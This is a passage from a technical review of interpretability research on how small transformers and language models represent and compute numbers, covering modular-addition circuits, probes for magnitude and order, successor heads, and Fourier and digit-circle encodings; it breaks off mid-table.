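Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how a small change to each number's embedding affects a candidate answer's score. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so the two effects should match. Their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the network with ordinary attention. The second, *distance irrelevance*, is low if the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula implies. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.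 When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, the networks switched sharply from one pattern to the other.

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the ReLU neurons in a range of networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, these inputs formed a filled disc for each circle, as midpoints do, whereas a Clock would produce only the edge. Across hundreds of trained networks, both kinds had neurons that fired most strongly when the two numbers were close together. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If this is right, the ReLU layer performs the essential nonlinear computation in both architectures,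 which makes these networks more relevant to feedforward layers than the original Clock account suggested.

Not all networks arrange numbers in a circle. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods of these networks for later study.

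### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran the feedforward layer on every input and found that it doubled the angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer does this. Its transformers had fixed attention and 512 ReLU neurons, again with $p = 59$. Nearly every neuron in the main network worked on a single circle. A neuron's input weights formed a wave across the numbers, shifted by some angle $\phi$, and its output weights formed a wave across the candidate answers, shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$. The neurons' shifts were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The same doubling and spread appeared in the networks that He and colleagues studied.

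Setting aside the factor for the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron with shift $\phi$ adds an amount proportional to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\gamma+2\phi)$$

to the score of the candidate at angle $\gamma$. The layer adds up these contributions over all the neurons on the circle. A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to cut it into narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is

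$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

The right-hand side is largest for the correct answer. The integral works because ReLU cuts off the lower half of each wave. The remaining bumps contain a component with twice the original frequency. The doubled output shift selects this component, and the others cancel if the shifts are evenly spread. Even ten evenly spaced neurons come close to the exact integral. With all three angles at zero, the rectangles add up to 0.63, compared with an exact area of 0.67.

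Yip and colleagues first measured the error on all inputs and found that the rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the circle. They then proved an upper bound on the error using the neurons' shifts and weights, without running the layer on any input, so the bound holds for every pair of numbers to be added. Part of the ReLU contributes nothing to the integral, and without that part the curve's slope never exceeds 2. A rectangle's height can therefore differ from the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance from the neuron's shift. Adding up these limits, with a small allowance for output shifts that aren't exactly doubled, gave error bounds of 48% to 70% for the four circles in the main network.

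Testing all 3,481 pairs is easy, so the bound's value as evidence comes from how little information it needs. If the layer were a table of unrelated entries, a proof would have to check every entry, because we could not infer from the entry for 7 + 8 whether the entry for 27 + 48 was right. In this layer, a few regularities in the weights limit the error for all pairs at once. Such a short proof can exist only if the layer's behaviour follows from those regularities, as proposed in the computational account.

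The bound is still too loose to guarantee a correct answer, because on a single circle the nearest wrong candidate scores within 1% of the right one. The network's perfect accuracy is known only from testing every pair. The pattern is also not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, and in 100 of them every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency. In those 100, the measured error was below 10% for 82% of the circles.

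Yip and colleagues also explain why a Pizza network's scores can look like a Clock's. The Clock formula fitted their main network's scores better than the Pizza formula, with $R^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit, so scores alone are a poor guide to the algorithm inside a network. Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raised the right answer's score where the Pizza algorithm is weakest, for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. This second wave may be why distance irrelevance was high in some networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now class with the Pizzas.

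He and colleagues tested the role of the nonlinearity by replacing ReLU after training. With $|x|$ or $x^2$ in its place, their network still answered every pair correctly. With $x$ or $x^3$, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. This fits the integral, because $|x|$ and $x^2$, like ReLU, produce a wave of twice the frequency from a plain wave, while $x$ and $x^3$ don't.

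### Addition inside a longer task

In all these experiments the network receives the two numbers directly. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a network that sometimes has to look up the value of a variable before adding. A typical input sets c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42 and then asks for b + 19, which is 36. The modulus is again 59. Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network still answered 99.4% of the questions about the omitted pairs correctly.

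The transformer has two layers, but Exoo and colleagues removed the first feedforward layer because the task didn't need it. Attention looks up which number belongs to each letter and brings both numbers to the position of the equals sign. Linear probes failed to recover the answer from the vector at that position before the remaining feedforward layer, but succeeded after it.

A linear probe fails before the feedforward layer because the layer's input is nearly the sum of one vector for each number. From such a sum, the probe can only add separate contributions from the two numbers, which is not enough for modular addition. The probe's success after the layer shows that the layer does the addition but not how, because a lookup table in its place would give the same probe results.

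The evidence for a rule comes from the missing pairs and from the neurons, whose inputs closely follow the expected sum of two waves. Exoo and colleagues also ran the addition part separately by feeding the layer the sum of the two number vectors, and it got 99.94% of all pairs right. The layer receives nearly the same vector for 3 + 4 as for b + 4 with b = 3, so an edit to its addition should change both answers. Exoo and colleagues analysed only one training run in detail.

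### From small networks to language models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a rule in a feedforward layer, but they provide much less evidence about how often this happens in a model trained on text. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, with weight decay strong enough to remove what it had memorised. A language model's training data contains some sums far more often than others, among a great deal of other text, so training may do little to remove a memorised answer to 2 + 2.

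Modular addition also suits a circular representation because its numbers form a cycle and the network never needs to estimate how large a sum is. Ordinary addition does require this, so it can lead to a different method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which small transformers split the addition of longer numbers into a separate stream for each digit. The method also depends on the nonlinearity. The gated layers of most recent language models can multiply directly, so they may not need to average and double angles.

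Finally, the small networks are trained only on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models contain more circuits, that their own analysis took much manual work, and that their progress measures apply to only one task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that compact mechanisms in language models coexist with memorised facts and rough heuristics. Ablating neurons that normally help to compute such a model's answers may leave those answers unchanged because another mechanism takes over.

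## Probes for size and order

Language models are too large for the weight-by-weight analysis that worked on small networks, so researchers usually begin by training probes on the vectors that a model produces for many numbers. Almost all the probes in this section use the residual stream. Every earlier layer contributes to it, so these probes can show that a model represents size, but not which layer is responsible. Only the work on "successor" features uses the output of a feedforward layer.

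### Reading a number's value

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They recorded the residual stream $h$ at the last digit of each number $n$. For every layer they then fitted a linear probe, a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ chosen so that

$$w \cdot h + b \approx \log_2 n .$$

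The researchers used the logarithm because the numbers ranged from tens to billions. "Linearly" in the title describes how the probe reads the vector, and doesn't mean the model spaces numbers evenly.

The probes' readings correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half of the readings at each layer were within 1% of the true number. In Llama 2 7B, numbers of the same length got similar readings after the first layer. The readings were close to the true values by layer 10 and became noisier again in late layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did no better than linear ones.

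This precision matters for addition. The circle method used for 27 + 48 needs a size estimate within 5 of the true sum, which allows an error of only 0.3% for a sum near 1,500. With a second circle of period 100, the estimate can be off by almost 50, or about 3%. Size estimates from these probes would often be too rough without the second circle, but might be good enough with it.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted similar probes to the residual streams of several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their numbers came in two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². For Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% when every number appeared in the same question format, but 19% for numbers in scientific papers. A probe trained on both notations fitted almost perfectly, but probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with $R^2$ of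 0.56 and 0.34. A probe can therefore rely on features that correlate with size in its training data but not elsewhere.

### A compressed scale

A probe is trained to find the direction that best matches its target, so a good fit to $\log n$ doesn't prove that a model spaces numbers logarithmically. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, therefore also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most without using the numbers' values. Each prompt gave a few examples of a number repeated after an equals sign, then a new number close to a power of ten and a final equals sign, where they read the residual stream.

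To describe the spacing, AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the ratio, $\beta$, of each step between successive powers of ten to the step before it. On an evenly spaced line, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the step from 10 to 100, so $\beta = 10$. On a logarithmic scale, all steps are equal, so $\beta = 1$. They found that $\beta$ was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, 1.05 for Mistral 7B and 1.33 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. When they switched to a supervised linear probe, the probe stretched the scale towards its target, and the values for Llama 2 and Mistral rose to 2.62 and 14.87, although the Mistral value is very uncertain.

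They also repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same length as the numbers' tokens. If the models represent value, numbers should line up in order much better than letter strings line up by length. They did in Llama 2, where the rank correlation was 0.97 for numbers and 0.45 for letters. But in Mistral the correlation was 0.89 for letters, close to the 0.96 for numbers, so much of its apparent number line may reflect length. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was lower for numbers (0.41) than for letters (0.56).

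In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between number representations instead of looking for a single direction. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences and compared the residual stream vectors at every pair of numbers. At the best-fitting layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic scale also fitted better at every layer in the second half of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, though its fit was weaker in Qwen.

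Cacioli argues that this result resolves a conflict with Zhu and colleagues, because a smooth logarithmic curve looks straight over short stretches. But Zhu and colleagues' probes also predicted the logarithm, so the two studies mostly agree. A possible reason for the compression is that small numbers are much more common in text, so a model benefits more from distinguishing 3 from 4 than 903 from 904. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Cacioli didn't train models on text with different number frequencies.

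Similar digits could produce some of the same pattern. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that language models mix numerical distance with string distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. By that measure, 101 is closer to 901 than to 99. Cacioli found that the number of digits explained only 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm, but this comparison does not control for shared digits. The 26 numbers also provide little evidence about circles for the last digit, because every number above 10 except 15 ends in 0.

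A logarithmic scale suits comparison better than addition. Adding the positions of 27 and 48 on such a scale gives the position of their product, 1,296, because $\log 27 + \log 48 = \log(27 \times 48)$. To estimate sums from a logarithmic scale, a model must therefore first convert it to a linear one, a nonlinear step that a feedforward layer could perform. The model might instead use a different part of the vector.

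### A line learned from neighbours

Letters, months and words for size also have an order, and a model could learn it without any numerals. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, tested this with one-layer transformers of about 50,000 parameters. Each had to learn a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary items, but was trained only on comparisons between neighbours. With 15 items, there are 28 training examples, counting both directions. The other 182 comparisons are between items further apart, such as the third and the ninth, so the model cannot look them up in memorised training examples.

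At its best point in training, the network answered the distant comparisons correctly. Singh found that the items' positions along the main direction of the embeddings, before any feedforward layer, correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks. The network was also more confident about items further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments.

Weight decay can explain the line. Suppose the network compares two items by a score $s_i$, the position of item $i$'s embedding along some fixed direction. Training requires each score to exceed the previous one by at least a margin $\gamma$. Weight decay favours short embeddings, so it removes everything that doesn't affect the score and makes each gap as small as allowed. For $N$ items numbered from 0, this gives

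$$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \frac{N-1}{2}\right),$$

an evenly spaced line centred on zero. Distant comparisons then come for free, since the gap between the third and ninth items is the sum of six smaller gaps. In the trained network, the items in the middle lay closer together than those at the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each.

The proof replaces attention and the feedforward layer with one fixed linear reading, so it does not show what the feedforward layer does. It also describes the final optimum, whereas the real network lost both its line and its accuracy with further training. Singh chose which point in training to analyse based on the network's accuracy on the distant pairs.

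The study then examined the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B for isolated words and digits. Along one of the leading directions, position correlated with rank at about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. The correlation for size adjectives, from "tiny" to "gigantic", fell between the two. The low correlation for months makes sense because they form a cycle, and other work finds circles for months and weekdays. The digits' order appeared only on the second most important direction, since the first mainly separated 0 from the rest.

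Singh also fitted a separate rank probe for each group of words. The directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosines below 0.2, and Singh concludes that each kind of order has its own subspace. The evidence for this is weak because many directions fit equally well with 10 or 12 items and vectors of more than a thousand coordinates, and unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular by default. The digit probe sometimes did worse on left-out digits than guessing the average rank, so its direction was not reliable.

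### Order in code, tables and text

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for lines in more natural material. In the residual streams of Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models, they probed for the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. For every value of each property, they also averaged the vectors and counted how many principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variation among the averages. An answer of one suggests a single line or a gentle curve. The scores are accuracies on new examples, except that the last row gives $R^2$:

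| Property | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Indentation | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 1–4 |
| Bracket depth | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.688 | 4–5 |

Only table columns and bracket depth gave one dominant component in all three models. But the bracket probes scored at least 99% on their training examples and only 53% to 57% on new ones, so they had largely memorised which bracket characters went with which depth. In the layer of Gemma 2 2B that Bassi and Tomar show in detail, depth 0 had its own direction, while the directions for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. A single outlying depth can produce a dominant component even if the other depths don't form a line.

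The averages for order of magnitude had no clear sequence. Bassi and Tomar also examined sparse-autoencoder features in the two Gemma models. Among the 20 features that varied most with a number's order of magnitude, none rose or fell steadily with it at any layer they tested.

This seems to conflict with Cacioli's logarithmic scale, but Cacioli used 26 numbers in five fixed sentences, whereas Bassi and Tomar used numbers of up to nine digits in many kinds of context. Yuchi and colleagues saw a similar contrast within one model, between a fixed question and scientific papers. They suggest that a model may represent the sizes of a year, a price and a page number in different parts of the vector. A clean line found with controlled prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the same line in every context.

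### Successor features in the first feedforward layer

"February" is followed by "March" and "32" by "33", and a model could handle both with one mechanism if it represented both items by their position in a sequence. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such a mechanism in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They studied Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, most closely. Three steps are enough to produce the next item:

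1. The first feedforward layer transforms the token's embedding.
2. One attention head in layer 12, the *successor head*, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix.
3. The model scores all tokens against the head's output as usual.

Gould and colleagues ran this path alone, without the layers in between. In a separate test on 64 real texts with numbered lists, the successor head always contributed more than any other head to predicting the correct next number.

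The probes in this study read the output of the first feedforward layer. Gould and colleagues first tested whether this output splits into a part for the position and a part for the type of sequence. They trained two linear maps to separate the parts, then combined the position from one word with the type from another. For example, the position of "February" and the type of "Monday" should give "Tuesday". The combined vector decoded to the right word for all 500 held-out pairs. The method also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training set, except that I, V and X decoded as letters of the alphabet. But when the successor head processed the combined vectors, it gave the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs and only 12.5% of the Roman numerals, so the maps had not captured exactly the information that the head uses.

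A sparse autoencoder then revealed ten features, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "second" and "February". To check that these features weren't an artefact of the autoencoder, Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe on number tokens alone to read the last digit. It gave the right digit for 94 of 102 other items, including months, number words and Roman numerals, where guessing would get about ten right. They also found that many of the layer's most important neurons for this task fire at every tenth number.

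Gould and colleagues therefore found directions shared by numbers and months, whereas Singh found separate ones. The two studies used different models and layers, and they also trained their probes for different tasks. Singh trained probes on about ten examples to place a whole sequence on a line, while Gould and colleagues trained theirs on several hundred number tokens to identify the last digit.

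Last digits do not suit some sequences. November is month 11, so it shares a last digit with January, and December shares one with February. The probe failed on January and December, and on three of the seven days.

To test the features' effects, Gould and colleagues subtracted one feature from a token's vector and added another. Replacing the 5 in "fifth" with a 7 made the successor head favour "eighth". When the new digit was at least as large as the old one, such changes worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Changes to a smaller digit mostly failed, because other information also makes the head favour larger items. The method didn't work for days or letters.

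The first feedforward layer supplies an item's position in its sequence, and the attention head moves that position forward. When Gould and colleagues translated the layer's output directly into a prediction, it gave the successor less than 1% of the time, and "Sunday" gave continuations such as "morning". In Pythia, the layer receives only the token's own embedding, so it maps each token to one fixed vector. A table with an entry for each word could do this by recording, for instance, that February is second. The step from one digit to the next would then be a rule that all the sequences share, though with only ten digits it could equally be a ten-entry table. Probing the layer's output also doesn't show how much of this structure the embeddings already contained. Finding out would require running the same probe on the layer's input.

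### Comparing quantities with units

Is 110 cm or 1.2 m larger? A person would probably convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked whether models do the same. For quantities with numbers $r_1, r_2$ and unit sizes $s_1, s_2$, the first is larger if

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) > 0 .$$

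The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. In the example they are about +1.96 and −2, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models answered well when the margin between the two quantities was large and much worse when it was near zero. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3 4B preferred one answer to the other. The exact margin explained 69% of the variation overall, but only 2% when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Two cruder facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% overall and 76% in the close cases. For example, a model that gave the unit more weight would correctly choose 1.2 m over 110 cm but would also choose it over 130 cm, which is wrong.

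They then intervened on the model's internal vectors at each layer and token position, without singling out feedforward layers. They used training to look for one part of the vector that carried the number difference and another that carried the unit difference. They replaced the first part with its counterpart from one question and the second with its counterpart from another. If the first question's numbers differ by +2 and the second's units by −3, the total is −1 and the model should choose the second quantity. The model's answers matched this prediction more often than when the researchers swapped parts for the two converted quantities, or for the original numbers and units. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit.

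These interventions are evidence for separate number and unit differences, but not for the crude comparison of signs, because the predicted answers came from the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule. The evidence for heuristics comes from the regressions. The search also had a lot of freedom, with 512 dimensions for each difference and 20,000 training examples, although the alternatives had the same total number of dimensions.

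### When the probe does the work

A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer that the network has already worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on random labels, with one fixed label per word. ELMo can't represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

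| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Only the random-label scores show a difference in quality between the two probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends this comparison.

Fitting a probe to random labels shows whether it can memorise its data, which is a particular danger with short sequences. Cacioli's probe for magnitude fitted perfectly at every layer because it had 4,096 coordinates for 26 numbers, so the fit was uninformative. Testing on new numbers also helps detect memorising, but it doesn't show whether the probe is calculating the value itself. If a model stored only the separate digits of 347, a linear probe could still recover the value as 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 7. A probe with a hidden layer can do more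 complex calculations. Using such a probe, Baeumel and colleagues saw signs of the result digits in a middle layer of their small addition models, but these signs had disappeared by the last layer. They concluded that the probe was doing part of the addition.

Another useful control is to probe a place where the information is not expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) studies number sequences. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the difference between the first two terms at one token position, but at another position they did worse than always guessing the average. The probe alone is therefore unlikely to explain the successful result.

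### When the network ignores what a probe finds

Readable quantities may also go unused. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this and other limits of the method. A small arithmetic model provides an especially clear case. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in another base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from zero on the right, is

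$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is also 15. The networks answered correctly for 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

Linear probes on the residual stream seemed to show that the network followed the formula. At the token for $D$, they recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with 0.96, while a regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50. But probes on networks with random weights also did well, in some cases almost as well as on trained networks. Random layers mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can combine these mixtures into something close to the quotient.

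Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the output positions read from the $D$ token through attention with the same information from another question. If this information included the quotient, taking it from a question with a different $N$ should have changed the answer. A different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, while a different $D$ changed it to the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was readable at the $D$ token, but only $D$ reached the output from there. The three inputs mostly reached the output positions separately and were combined there.

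Larger models show similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues could read the first number of a sum from every later token, but patching a token hardly changed the answer unless it was part of a number or came last. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe to tell which of two numbers in different notations was larger. Across seven models, the probe was right 93% to 99% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever its size.

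The layer with the clearest geometry may be the wrong place to intervene. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli pushed the residual stream along the direction for size while the model compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, this affected the answer about four times as much as a push in a random direction, though it moved the probability by only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. Later layers might use size in a nonlinear way that a push along one direction misses.

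## Fourier analysis of number representations

A probe for size can miss a number's last digit, which repeats every ten numbers. Fourier analysis can find repeating patterns like this because it breaks a sequence into waves. Nanda and colleagues used it on small networks trained on modular addition, and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) applied it to the number embeddings of language models.

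### A Fourier transform across number tokens

Let $x_n$ be Llama 3's embedding for the number $n$, from 0 to 999. If we put these vectors in numerical order and follow one coordinate, we get a sequence of 1,000 values. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the sequence contains a wave of each frequency. For $N$ numbers, Fu and colleagues define it as

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \exp(-2\pi i \nu n).$$

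The frequency $\nu$ is the number of cycles per step, so the period is $T = 1/\nu$. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the transform can detect a wave wherever its peaks fall. If the embeddings contain a wave of frequency $\nu$, the terms of the sum reinforce each other; otherwise they mostly cancel. The power $\|F_\nu\|^2$ sums the squared magnitudes over all coordinates. A *spike* at period $T$ means that the power at $\nu = 1/T$ is much higher than at nearby frequencies.

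At period 10, the exponential has the same value for 7, 17, 27 and every other number that ends in 7. The power there depends only on ten average representations, one for each last digit. A spike shows that these averages differ, but not how much the representations of individual numbers vary around them. Similarly, a spike at period 2 shows that the average representations of odd and even numbers differ. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 need not be separate features, because any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a mixture of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

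### A line plus circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the numbers up to 360 through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and transformed the residual stream after the first layer. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation was also close to a straight number line. They combined the two findings in one formula. Measured from the average vector, the code for $n$ is

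$$h(n) \approx n\,u + \sum_{T \in \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} \left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right) p_T + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right) q_T\right].$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the line, and $p_T$ and $q_T$ span the plane of the circle with period $T$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole code a helix because, with only one circle, the numbers would lie on a corkscrew-shaped curve. The "circle" of period 2 has just two points, because its sine is zero for every whole number.

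This helical code contains the line and the circles that the angle method needs. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so the fit is not independent evidence that the model uses this period over others. The line is also limited, because values along the main direction jumped at 100 when they included three-digit numbers. Their patching experiments suggest that models use the helix for addition.

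### One circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. For example, the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. A noisy estimate of size would give answers slightly too high or too low. Comparisons showed a similar pattern. When two numbers differed in a single digit, the model chose the wrong one in 6% of cases if the units differed and in 8% if the hundreds did, although numbers that differ in the hundreds are much further apart.

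Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit, reading the residual stream at a number's last token. Each probe maps the vector to two coordinates, which should match the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

for a digit $d$. On numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. For digits in other bases, the accuracy was usually no more than 20%. A single circle for the whole value, up to 2,000, gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

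The comparison with a single circle is somewhat unfair, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, while neighbouring base 10 digits are 36 degrees apart. Base 2 digits are 180 degrees apart and still did much worse than base 10, although the probes had to get up to eleven digits right. The result is more surprising for Llama 3 than for Mistral, because Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, while Llama 3's represents 347 as one token, so the model has to learn from text that it contains a 4.

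This code differs slightly from the helix. On a circle for the tens digit, the numbers 40 to 49 all share one point, whereas a smooth wave of period 100 changes a little with each number. Both repeat every hundred numbers, so finding that period doesn't distinguish them.

To test whether Llama 3 uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the 7 this way should change the answer to 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change along a single line representing the number's value worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably also represents the number in another form.

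Cacioli objects that digits are a real feature but secondary to logarithmic size. That comparison did not control for shared digits, so its result is compatible with a separate circle for each digit.

### Recovering exact values from waves

The rough readings of Zhu and colleagues' linear probes might mean that models represent numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead blamed the probes and built one that expects waves. For an embedding $x$, it gives each candidate number $n$ the score

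$$\text{score}(n) = (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\cdot(W_{\text{out}}\,s(n)),$$

where $s(n)$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of $n$, and training sets only the two matrices. Since $s(n)$ exists for every number, the probe can recognise a number that was missing from its training set. This matters because a model has only one embedding for 42, so a probe that trained on 42 could simply memorise it.

Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For nearly all of them, it was almost always right on numbers from 0 to 999 that had been left out of its training. It did better than linear and logarithmic probes and a probe based on binary digits. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order, so its accuracy depended on structure in the original embeddings.

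OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little wave structure and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A model can therefore add well without clear waves in its embeddings, perhaps because later layers compute the necessary encoding.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misidentified only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers until the probe identified them correctly, without training the model on arithmetic. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the model's calculations depend partly on the pattern the probe found.

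A number's embedding is the same wherever the number appears. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines numbers in context, using text about medicine, cooking, dates and arithmetic. Its new probe learned the frequency, height and shift of each wave instead of using a fixed list. Across the layers of six models from the same three families, the sinusoidal probes mostly recovered numbers left out of training with more than 90% accuracy, with the first and last layers as the main exceptions. A probe trained on all layers but one usually worked on the missing layer, so the residual stream seems to encode numbers in much the same way through most of the model.

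Probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar got weak results for orders of magnitude in web text, but they studied other models and did not look for waves, so the success on ordinary text limits how far their results generalize.

Llama 3 splits numbers longer than three digits into several tokens, and the vector at the last token can carry information about the earlier ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe recovered the immediately preceding token from this vector with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy was close to zero for tokens five places back.

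When the model was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues also moved its vectors towards one that the probe decodes as the right answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The researchers supplied the right answer, so the experiment shows that later layers can use such vectors, but not how the model calculates them.

### Circles for weekdays and months

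In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for circles without choosing concepts in advance. They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then looked for groups that no single direction could describe. A circle has this property because its two coordinates depend on each other. For example, the rightmost point can have only one height. They found ordered circles for weekdays and months in both models, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

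They then tested the models on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday:

| Model | Weekday questions (49) | Month questions (144) |
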